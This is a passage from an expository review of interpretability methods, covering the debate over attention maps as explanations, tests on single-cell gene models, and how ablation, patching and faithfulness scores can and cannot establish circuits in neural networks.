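The best-known argument about attention maps concerned models simpler than today's transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied networks that read a text in both directions, produce a vector for each word, and average those vectors with a single attention layer to make a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

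"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between the attention and gradient rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

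"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change a model's prediction. It shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the model attended most to the word "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights on this review typically moved the score by 0.006. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Someone shown those weights would explain the same prediction differently.

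In a simpler network, where each word's vector depends only on that word, agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This makes sense because in the two-way network the vector for "was" also carries information about nearby words, so the model can put less attention on "waste" without losing much information. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so they probably resemble the two-way network.

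In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether attention weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, regardless of how earlier layers built those inputs. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classifier. Removing the input with the highest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither removal changed the model's decision, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

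Serrano and Smith also removed inputs one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but in ten of the 16 models that mix information between words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

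Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In a working model, the same parameters produce the weights for every review, so the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that the alternative weights perform less reliably than the learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a model to give similar predictions with very different attention worked for classification, but failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference.

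So Jain and Wallace overstated how freely attention can vary. But the objection doesn't explain the weak agreement between attention and other measures, or Serrano and Smith's results. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and regard attention maps as useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the heads.

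*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows why the test is needed. It examines cases where a language model uses a word that the prompt forbids. Where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The average attention map therefore doesn't reveal the cause of the failures, although averaging over all heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads.

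### Attention between genes

This dispute matters in practice to biologists. Models such as scGPT and Geneformer are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. They treat genes roughly as a language model treats words, so they also have attention maps, and researchers often read strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, tested attention maps against experiments in which scientists turned down one gene at a time in the human cell line K562 and recorded which other genes changed in activity. For each of 280 perturbations, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention between them and the perturbed gene in layer 13 of Geneformer, a layer chosen in advance using different data. The rankings were scored by AUROC, the chance that a gene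 that responded ranks above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

Attention scored 0.704, and the correlation between the two genes' activity, which requires no neural network, scored 0.703. Three even simpler measures scored from 0.81 to 0.88: how much a gene's activity varies, its average activity, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. These measures are the same whichever gene the scientists perturbed, so they contain no information about which gene regulates which. They work because some genes are much more likely than others to show a detectable change, whatever the cause.

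A statistical model with only the three simple measures scored 0.895 over about 560,000 pairs of genes, and adding attention did not improve the score (it changed by −0.0004).

In RPE1 cells, a line of retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation, at 0.75 against 0.66. This doesn't show that Geneformer had learned something about regulation, because the three simple measures scored between 0.80 and 0.87, and adding attention to them improved the combined score by only 0.0001. Kendiukhov attributes attention's lead over correlation to its tracking the general responsiveness of genes better. In another experiment on K562 cells, in which scientists turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65.

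Kendiukhov also tested the method on simulated cells with known links between genes, and it detected the regulation easily. This test was slightly generous because the simulation removed differences in how much genes vary, which were the strongest alternative to attention in the real data.

Attention can score poorly on this task and still contain biological information. Kendiukhov compared attention and correlation with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links. Attention scored 0.75 in its best layer, and correlation scored 0.65. Correcting for how similarly each pair of genes behaves hardly reduced this advantage, but in layer 13, correcting for the activity of the individual genes removed about three quarters of attention's advantage over chance. In the title of the 2026 preprint, Kendiukhov had claimed more broadly that attention reflects which genes are active together and carries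 no regulatory signal of its own. The published title is limited to the claim that attention adds nothing for predicting the targets of a perturbation, which fits the evidence better.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov then tried ablation, ranking Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each one's attention matched TRRUST. If the top heads handle regulation, removing them should lower the prediction score. Removing the top 50 lowered it from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

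Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the preprint's supplement reports that removing 50 random heads had no significant effect. The result for removing 20 may therefore depend on which heads were sampled.

The score itself also has a problem. According to the supplement, it was computed from the ablated model's own attention, so the experiment tested whether removing some heads makes the remaining attention worse at ranking genes. If Kendiukhov read that attention from layer 13, as the starting value of 0.704 suggests, then removing anything later in the network could not have changed the score. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, gave exactly 0.704. The "regulatory" heads evidently matter for something, even if not for this score,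 because in a separate check, disrupting them changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads.

The scGPT results have fewer of these problems. Kendiukhov removed heads from the running model and measured how well the model's attention matched known links in three tissues. Removing the 20 highest-scoring heads did less damage than removing 20 random ones in two tissues but more in the third, and all three differences were within the variation between random samples. So high-scoring heads are not reliably the important ones, as we would expect if a head's attention map is a poor guide to its role.

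### Circuits in the cell and circuits in the model

Biologists use "circuit" for genes that regulate one another in a cell, while interpretability researchers use it for a part of a model. Kendiukhov's introduction uses the word in both senses. It mentions extracting "regulatory circuits" from attention and, in the next paragraph, the "computational circuits" that researchers have found in language models.

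Showing that gene A regulates gene B requires intervening on A in a cell, while showing that a group of heads produces a prediction requires intervening on those heads. Either claim can be true without the other. A model might predict gene activity through a well-defined circuit that relies entirely on correlations, in which case the circuit would be real but would tell us little about the cell. Or a head's attention might match known links between genes even though that head has little effect on the model's predictions.

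Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) uses a better method to look for circuits in Geneformer. It splits the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, removes one feature at a time, and measures how every feature in the later layers responds. Starting from 120 features in 200 cells, the method found 52,116 edges. In about 80 per cent of them, removing the earlier feature weakened the later one. Among the edges where both features had biological labels, 53 per cent joined features that shared at least one label. For example, a DNA repair feature in the first layer affected a DNA damage feature in the next.

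This is much closer to the 2020 meaning of "circuit" than an attention map is, because the nodes are features and the edges come from interventions. But the edges are total effects, so they don't have to be direct connections. If removing a feature in the first layer changes one in the last, the influence may have passed through any of the layers in between.

Kendiukhov turned these edges into predictions about genes and compared them with the K562 experiments. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The predicted and actual sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of only 0.038. For 36 of the 599 perturbed genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responding genes than expected, but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance. So even careful tracing inside the model revealed very little about regulation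 in the cell. Kendiukhov attributes this to the model learning which genes are active together rather than which ones cause changes in others.

The map of the model was also incomplete because it started from features that already had clear biological labels. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 active features in one layer and found about 1.4 million edges. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no biological label, so the earlier selection would have missed them. Features also overlapped heavily. Removing three related features together had only about 59 per cent of the sum of their separate effects.

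### What token ablation leaves open

Unlike an attention map, token ablation is an intervention, so it can show that the answer depends on a word. The result still needs careful interpretation, because removing a word also changes how the model divides its attention among the others. This is how deleting "The" could have a large effect in the made-up example at the start of this section, even though "The" contains no information about Rome.

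More fundamentally, token ablation tests only how outputs depend on inputs. Suppose one model works out the city at the "Colosseum" position and then moves "Rome" to the last position, while another moves the landmark's identity to the last position and works out the city there. If the two models give the same output for every input, they will also respond identically to every deletion. Token ablation therefore can't tell them apart, even though their circuits are quite different.

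This is why the object tokens in Zhang and colleagues' Circuit 1 can be essential to the answer without revealing which heads or MLPs use them. Token ablation is still a good first step because it can narrow hundreds of video tokens down to a few dozen whose effects are worth tracing through the network.

### Blocking a route

Attention knockout leaves every token in place and intervenes inside the model, stopping one group of positions from attending to another. To do this, the researcher sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the model converts them into weights. Those weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still one.

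*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how information gets from an image to the answer. The last position could attend directly to the image tokens, or it could attend to the words of the question after they have collected visual information. Earlier knockout studies had disagreed about which route models take.

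Salazar and colleagues compared knockout with activation patching. They asked the same question about two images with different answers, then copied the activations at the text positions from one run into the other. The image tokens now pointed to one answer and the text tokens to the other, so the model's choice showed which it was relying on. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on ordinary photographs:

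| Task | Answer followed the image tokens | Accuracy change, direct route blocked | Accuracy change, image-to-text route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 96.7% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Say how two objects are placed | 8.6% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Say where an object is | 10.1% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

When naming objects, the model relied almost entirely on the image tokens. Yet blocking the direct route didn't lower accuracy, which rose by 1.4 points (about two of the 146 photographs). Someone who saw only the knockout result would probably conclude that the model doesn't use the direct route.

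A third experiment helped to explain this. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and copied in the text activations from a run with the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly 82 per cent of the time, so the text positions contain enough information to answer, and the model can use them when the direct route is blocked. Knockout therefore tests whether the model can answer without a route. To test whether the model uses that route when nothing is blocked, researchers can patch between two normal images.

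The same caution applies to the attention-blocking experiment in the earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. A model may normally attend to the object from the last position even if it still answers most questions when that attention is blocked.

The route also depended on the prompt. When the prompt listed possible answers, object naming shifted partly towards the text route, though accuracy barely changed. A claim about how a model recognises objects may therefore hold for only one prompt format.

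Salazar and colleagues call these routes "pathways" and leave finding the heads and MLPs behind them to later work. That work would mean patching one component at a time, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did with attention heads, and then testing the connections.

### What each kind of evidence supports

For the Colosseum sentence, here is what a researcher could say on the basis of each kind of evidence, roughly in order of how close it comes to a circuit:

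1. An attention map: this head draws heavily on the "Colosseum" position when it writes at "in".
2. An attention map together with the head's value and output weights: what the head copies from that position directly raises the score of "Rome". Later components may still cancel it.
3. Token ablation: the answer depends on the word "Colosseum", through some part of the model.
4. Attention knockout: the model can, or can't, answer without "in" attending directly to "Colosseum". If it can, it may still normally use that route.
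5. Activation patching at one position: at this layer, the vector at "Colosseum" carries information that the model uses to choose between "Rome" and "Paris".
6. Patching or ablating a single component: this head affects the answer on sentences like the ones tested. Other heads may matter too, including backups that the test didn't reveal.
7. Path patching, followed by a test that ablates everything outside the proposed subgraph: these components and connections are enough to preserve the behaviour on the tested sentences. This is the first result on the list that supports a circuit claim in the behaviour-preserving sense. A claim in the 2020 sense would also have to say what each feature represents and how the weights turn "Colosseum" into "Rome".

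## Whether preserving a behaviour identifies a mechanism

Many of the field's core papers rely mainly on ablating everything outside a subgraph and checking that the behaviour survives. This is also the strongest evidence on the list above. But a subgraph can pass this test even if the model also produces the behaviour in another way, and two subgraphs with no components in common can both pass.

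### Two paths to one output

Suppose a late component raises the score of "Rome" if component A or component B is active. Both are active on the Colosseum sentence and inactive on the Louvre sentence. Write 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and let the late component fire when A + B is at least 1. To test a circuit, we run the Colosseum sentence and hold A or B at its Louvre value if it is outside the circuit:

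| What we keep | A | B | Does the late component fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the full model) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | no |

Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, are each a perfectly faithful circuit alone, and neither could be any smaller. The model doesn't need both, because if either is removed, the other still produces the answer.

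An automated search would probably report only one of them. If ACDC tested A first, for example, it would delete A because the output wouldn't change, and it would then have to keep B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. Disabling the reported circuit would not stop the model from saying "Rome", because whichever of A or B was left out would still produce that answer.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect this, because only the circuit with both components passes. But a real model has far too many sets of components to test them all.

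Even after finding both components, we wouldn't know how many mechanisms the model uses. A and B might be two heads that copy the same fact from "Colosseum", in which case the model has one method implemented twice. Or A might copy the fact while B promotes "Rome" whenever the prompt mentions an ancient monument. Those are two methods, and they would give different answers for the Parthenon. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of circuits.

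### How many explanations fit a tiny network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They ran every possible subnetwork with all the other neurons and connections removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that matched its activations. There were about 536 ways to do this per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

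A single neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. We can't tell from the activations alone which threshold to use.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two formulas for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a group of neurons held an intermediate result, such as "A or B", they swapped those neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. This result is more worrying than the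 85 circuits, because the test intervenes on the algorithm's proposed steps as well as checking the final answer.

The problem got worse as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit-based explanations rising from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation.

Some of these alternatives are surely trivial, since adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the search counted both. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

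A better objection is that these networks had a lot of spare capacity for one simple task. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do thousands of things with the same weights, so it may have less room for alternatives. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, though those layers were tiny.

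*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites some direct evidence from language models. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits while penalising overlap with those already found, and concluded that a single task can have several structurally distinct, faithful circuits.

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as its rivals agree about everything we care about. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict a model's output could use either formula for XOR. But the choice matters in the monument example, because the two accounts of B disagree about prompts that mention the Parthenon.

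### What a faithfulness score measures

The result of an ablation test also depends on how we ablate. In the toy case, suppose we replace missing components with their averages over equal numbers of Colosseum and Louvre sentences. A and B then each have the value 0.5, which adds up to 1, so the late component fires and an empty circuit preserves the behaviour.

Real cases are less extreme, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that published scores are very sensitive to such details. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

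- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate at every token or only some
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier papers, and no two had made all six choices the same way. Wang and colleagues specified the circuit for the names task as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by keeping whole heads. This matters because a head that stays active can also send its output along connections outside the circuit.

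In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much keeping extra edges can inflate a circuit's score. They took the edges common to all their circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. Accuracy was between 12 and 62 per cent, depending on the model, when they kept only those edges, and between 51 and 99 per cent when they kept every outgoing edge from the same components. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points.

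Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. Methodological choices, including the choice of corrupted prompt, help define what the circuit has to do, so scores from different set-ups don't measure the same thing.

A circuit's faithfulness score can also exceed 1, the score that would mean it matched the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. As the researchers added more features to their circuits, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and unevenly, so adding a genuine part of the mechanism can make the score worse. A circuit can therefore score near 1 because the effects of the parts it omits happen to cancel out.

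### Six published circuits under stricter tests

One way to make the standard clearer is to decide in advance what an ideal circuit would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an example is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
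- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern, toy transformer | fail | pass | pass |
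| Completing Python documentation, toy transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object names, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only one of these models trained on ordinary text at scale, failed every test. Removing about half of the edges in the years circuit, or about a fifth of those in the names circuit, caused no loss of faithfulness.

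These tests are harsh, since a circuit that is even slightly worse than the model on every example would fail the equivalence test. Passing is also less informative than it looks. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

They therefore also compared each circuit with random subgraphs. The names and years circuits were both more faithful than random subgraphs with 90 per cent of the model's edges. So researchers had found something real about GPT-2 small, but not a self-contained part of the network that did the whole job and nothing else.

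### An intervention can open a route the model wasn't using

The interventions described so far keep or remove whole components. Researchers looking for a feature often patch one direction in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, describes how this can mislead.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the Colosseum sentence and −1 on the Louvre sentence, but no later component uses it. The second would raise the score of "Rome" if it were positive, but it is 0 on both sentences. The activation therefore doesn't affect the choice between the two cities. Patching the whole activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

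Now patch only the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Louvre activation changes by the difference between the two runs along $v$:

$$(-1,0) + \big[v\cdot\big((1,0)-(-1,0)\big)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the score of "Rome" goes up. The patch did this by moving a difference that normally doesn't affect the output into a dormant pathway, so the higher score doesn't show that we have found the direction in which the model stores the city. A search for the direction with the largest effect could easily pick out one like this.

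According to Méloux and colleagues (2025), Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that explanations from their method for finding such directions still let us predict and control what the model does. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to steer a model, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the model normally does something else.

### How much do circuits change from run to run?

The rival explanations so far came from deliberate searches, or from examples built to have them. Researchers also get different circuits when they repeat the same search. They usually measure the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in both together. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33.

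Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample and asked how much it would vary. They resampled the original prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original ones.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, on six tasks and five models. Sheng and Fu trained two models to predict steps in formal proofs, one dense and the other with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero, and compared their circuits.

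| What differs | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled, same task (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Prompts paraphrased, same task (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.80 |
| New sample of words, Pythia-1.4b, same task (Makou and colleagues) | 0.39 |
| Search method, same task (Li and Subramani) | 0.23 |
| Task, same search method (Li and Subramani) | 0.56 |
| Dense or sparse model, top ten heads, ties broken by head number (Sheng and Fu) | 0.67 |
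| The same, ties broken at random (Sheng and Fu) | 0.03 |

These figures come from different models and kinds of component, so small differences between rows mean little. Within a single study, however, Li and Subramani found more overlap between circuits for two different tasks than between the circuits two methods found for the same task. Using overlap to decide whether two tasks share a mechanism therefore requires finding both circuits with the same method.

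The last two rows show that overlap can easily be accidental. Sheng and Fu ranked attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, and many heads tied. Their software broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to select heads with the same numbers in both models. When they broke ties at random, nearly all of the apparent agreement disappeared.

Low overlap between two models is also hard to interpret. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so separately trained models could carry out the same algorithm in differently numbered heads and show no overlap.

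The resampling results also need some caution because many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found matched the model poorly. After resampling, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of prompts on average. In an extreme case, for the names task in a Llama model with a billion parameters, two versions of the method produced circuits of six and nine edges with only one edge in common, and both disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of prompts. If two different circuits both match the model, the evidence doesn't single out either, but differences between poor circuits don't show that more than one good circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with the lack of a unique answer but doesn't prove it, since some of it could be noise that better methods or more data would remove.

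### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with circuits that worked. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence, which is what induction heads do. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, and added a control with a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five models, which gave 75 circuits. Except in the smallest model, each circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy.

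The circuits seemed to depend on how common the words were. Circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for words in different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. This might suggest that these models have a mechanism specifically for rare words.

To test this, the researchers took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core of edges shared by all bands. If these edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1. Without the core, the band-specific edges couldn't do the task at all.

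Repeated searches within one band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. ACDC seems to have chosen more or less arbitrarily among interchangeable edges, as in the toy case with A and B.

To check that their method could detect a difference when one existed, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference.

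This is the best evidence so far that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism, but it has some weak points. In the largest model, circuits from common words scored only 72 per cent on rare words, while circuits from rare words scored 92 per cent on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the greater size of the rare-word circuits, which is plausible because it didn't recur on a grammar task where those circuits were not consistently larger. They also swapped activations at the last position between bands and found that the model's answer followed the swap at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer, because that position may already contain the answer by the later layers. Copying a word is also about as simple as a language task can be, and a model might well have several methods for something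 like arithmetic.

Other research suggests that mechanisms can be more stable than the circuits that implement them. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as described by Makou and colleagues, tracked how Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters performed the names task and a few others during training. Individual heads gained and lost their roles, but the algorithm stayed the same. According to Sheng and Fu, the types of component also persisted. So "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it" could be true of a family of models, even if any particular list of heads holds for only one of them at one stage of training.

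Some of Sheng and Fu's proofs required combining two simpler steps. For these, they ablated the components that were in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuits for its steps. In the sparse model, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler steps stayed above 99 per cent. The circuit's exact membership may have been partly arbitrary, but it still supported a correct prediction about which abilities the ablation would impair.

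Conversely, one circuit can implement several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced the names task prompt by prompt and found that the same name mover head could carry quite different signals depending on how the sentence was worded. A list of heads would be the same for all of these sentences, so it would not show this difference.

### One circuit for unrelated tasks

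Li and Subramani tested whether a circuit for one task is specific to that task. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the top 10 per cent of attention heads and MLP layers by estimated importance. The circuit for a task consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. With EAP-IG, these components made up a median of 89 per cent of the selection for a single example, so the circuits were consistent across examples.

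The circuits weren't specific to their tasks, however. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. The circuits for addition and school science questions were largely the same. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were entire MLP layers.

This isn't so surprising, since removing several whole MLP layers would damage almost anything a model does. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced components with averages instead of zeros. They also selected components by importance without requiring the selected set to preserve the behaviour, so the study does not directly test circuits like the one for the names task, whose nodes are all attention heads. But it does undermine the common inference from shared components to a shared algorithm. Merullo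 and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the heads in the names circuit of GPT-2 Medium were also used in a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. If circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap heavily, the shared components could just be general-purpose.

Circuits made of smaller parts were more specific to their task but less consistent across examples. With single MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons common to half of the examples made up only about 4 per cent of those selected for any one example. Features from sparse autoencoders, which we might expect to combine the advantages of larger and smaller parts, behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

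### Can we require circuits to be stable?

If circuits vary because the search picks up accidental details of a dataset, an obvious remedy is to keep only the parts that don't vary. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, such as 0.6.
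2. Search for the circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions.
4. Keep the components that appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, such as 0.95, allowing for sampling error.

Each component that survives would also survive, with 99.9 per cent confidence, if someone made up to $r$ changes to the original dataset by adding, removing or replacing examples. If $p$ is the probability of deletion, then

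$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the default values for image classifiers, the fraction is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the researchers reached guarantees of up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For ImageNet classes, the best ones used 34 per cent of the network and recognised their class 95 per cent of the time, while ordinary circuits used 70 per cent of the network and were 83 per cent accurate. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits solved the names task perfectly with 58 per cent fewer edges than before.

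On one set of difficult photographs, though, the full network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so the circuits were not doing what the model does. Like the zebra circuits, each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so it could have scored 100 per cent by always naming that class.

The guarantee also doesn't address the problem with A and B. If the search always examines A first, it deletes A and keeps B on every version of the dataset, so B is certified even though A would have done just as well. If the order is random, each component appears in about half of the runs, so neither reaches the 95 per cent threshold and the certified circuit contains neither. Certification can show that a circuit doesn't depend on a few chance examples, but not that there was no alternative.

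### What a preserved behaviour establishes

If the model still answers "Rome" when everything outside a circuit is set to its Louvre value, the circuit carries enough information to determine the answer. This shows where the model can do the task, and if the result holds on new sentences of the same kind, it isn't a fluke of the original ones.

A subgraph that preserves a behaviour may not be how the model normally does the task. In GPT-2 small, a subgraph that left out the name movers could preserve nearly all of the behaviour by using backup heads, which contribute much less when the model is intact. The ablation meant to isolate the circuit would itself have activated those backup heads.

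To learn what the circuit computes, researchers have to find out what its parts respond to and what they pass on. Wang and colleagues did this by altering the sentences to separate a signal about the name "John" from one about its position. Their experiment distinguished between two algorithms that the same heads could have run, which they could not have done by testing only whether those heads preserve the behaviour.

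## What a circuit claim should state and show

Wang and colleagues measured how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name survives when they ablate every head except 26. They also concluded that the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework for judging circuit claims, describes every finding in the field as a number and a sentence, and warns that the sentence often goes beyond what the number supports. Researchers have proposed several standards to address this, some for what authors should state and others for the tests they should run.

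### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow their standard from econometrics. An economist who finds that people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't can't conclude from that alone that the course raised wages. They also have to explain why the comparison isolates the effect of the course, for example by assuming that the two groups would have earned the same without it. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but everyone can see which assumptions are in dispute.

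Lin and Liu want papers on mechanistic interpretability to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only reports an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning by which the experiment singles out this cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test the core assumptions, show how the conclusion changes when they are false, or say what finding would count against them. (Their introduction requires this for at least one core assumption, their detailed protocol for all of them.)
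5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails.

For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch does not open a route that is normally dormant, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Suppose that patching one head on the Louvre sentence makes the model answer "Rome", and a paper concludes that this head carries the identity of the landmark. If the second assumption is false, the experiment shows only that the head *can* affect the answer in this way, and the paper should say so.

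A faithfulness score describes what happened when the researchers intervened. It doesn't replace these assumptions, which explain why the result points to one mechanism. Lin and Liu call the common practice of reporting the score as though it settled that question "validation metric substitution".

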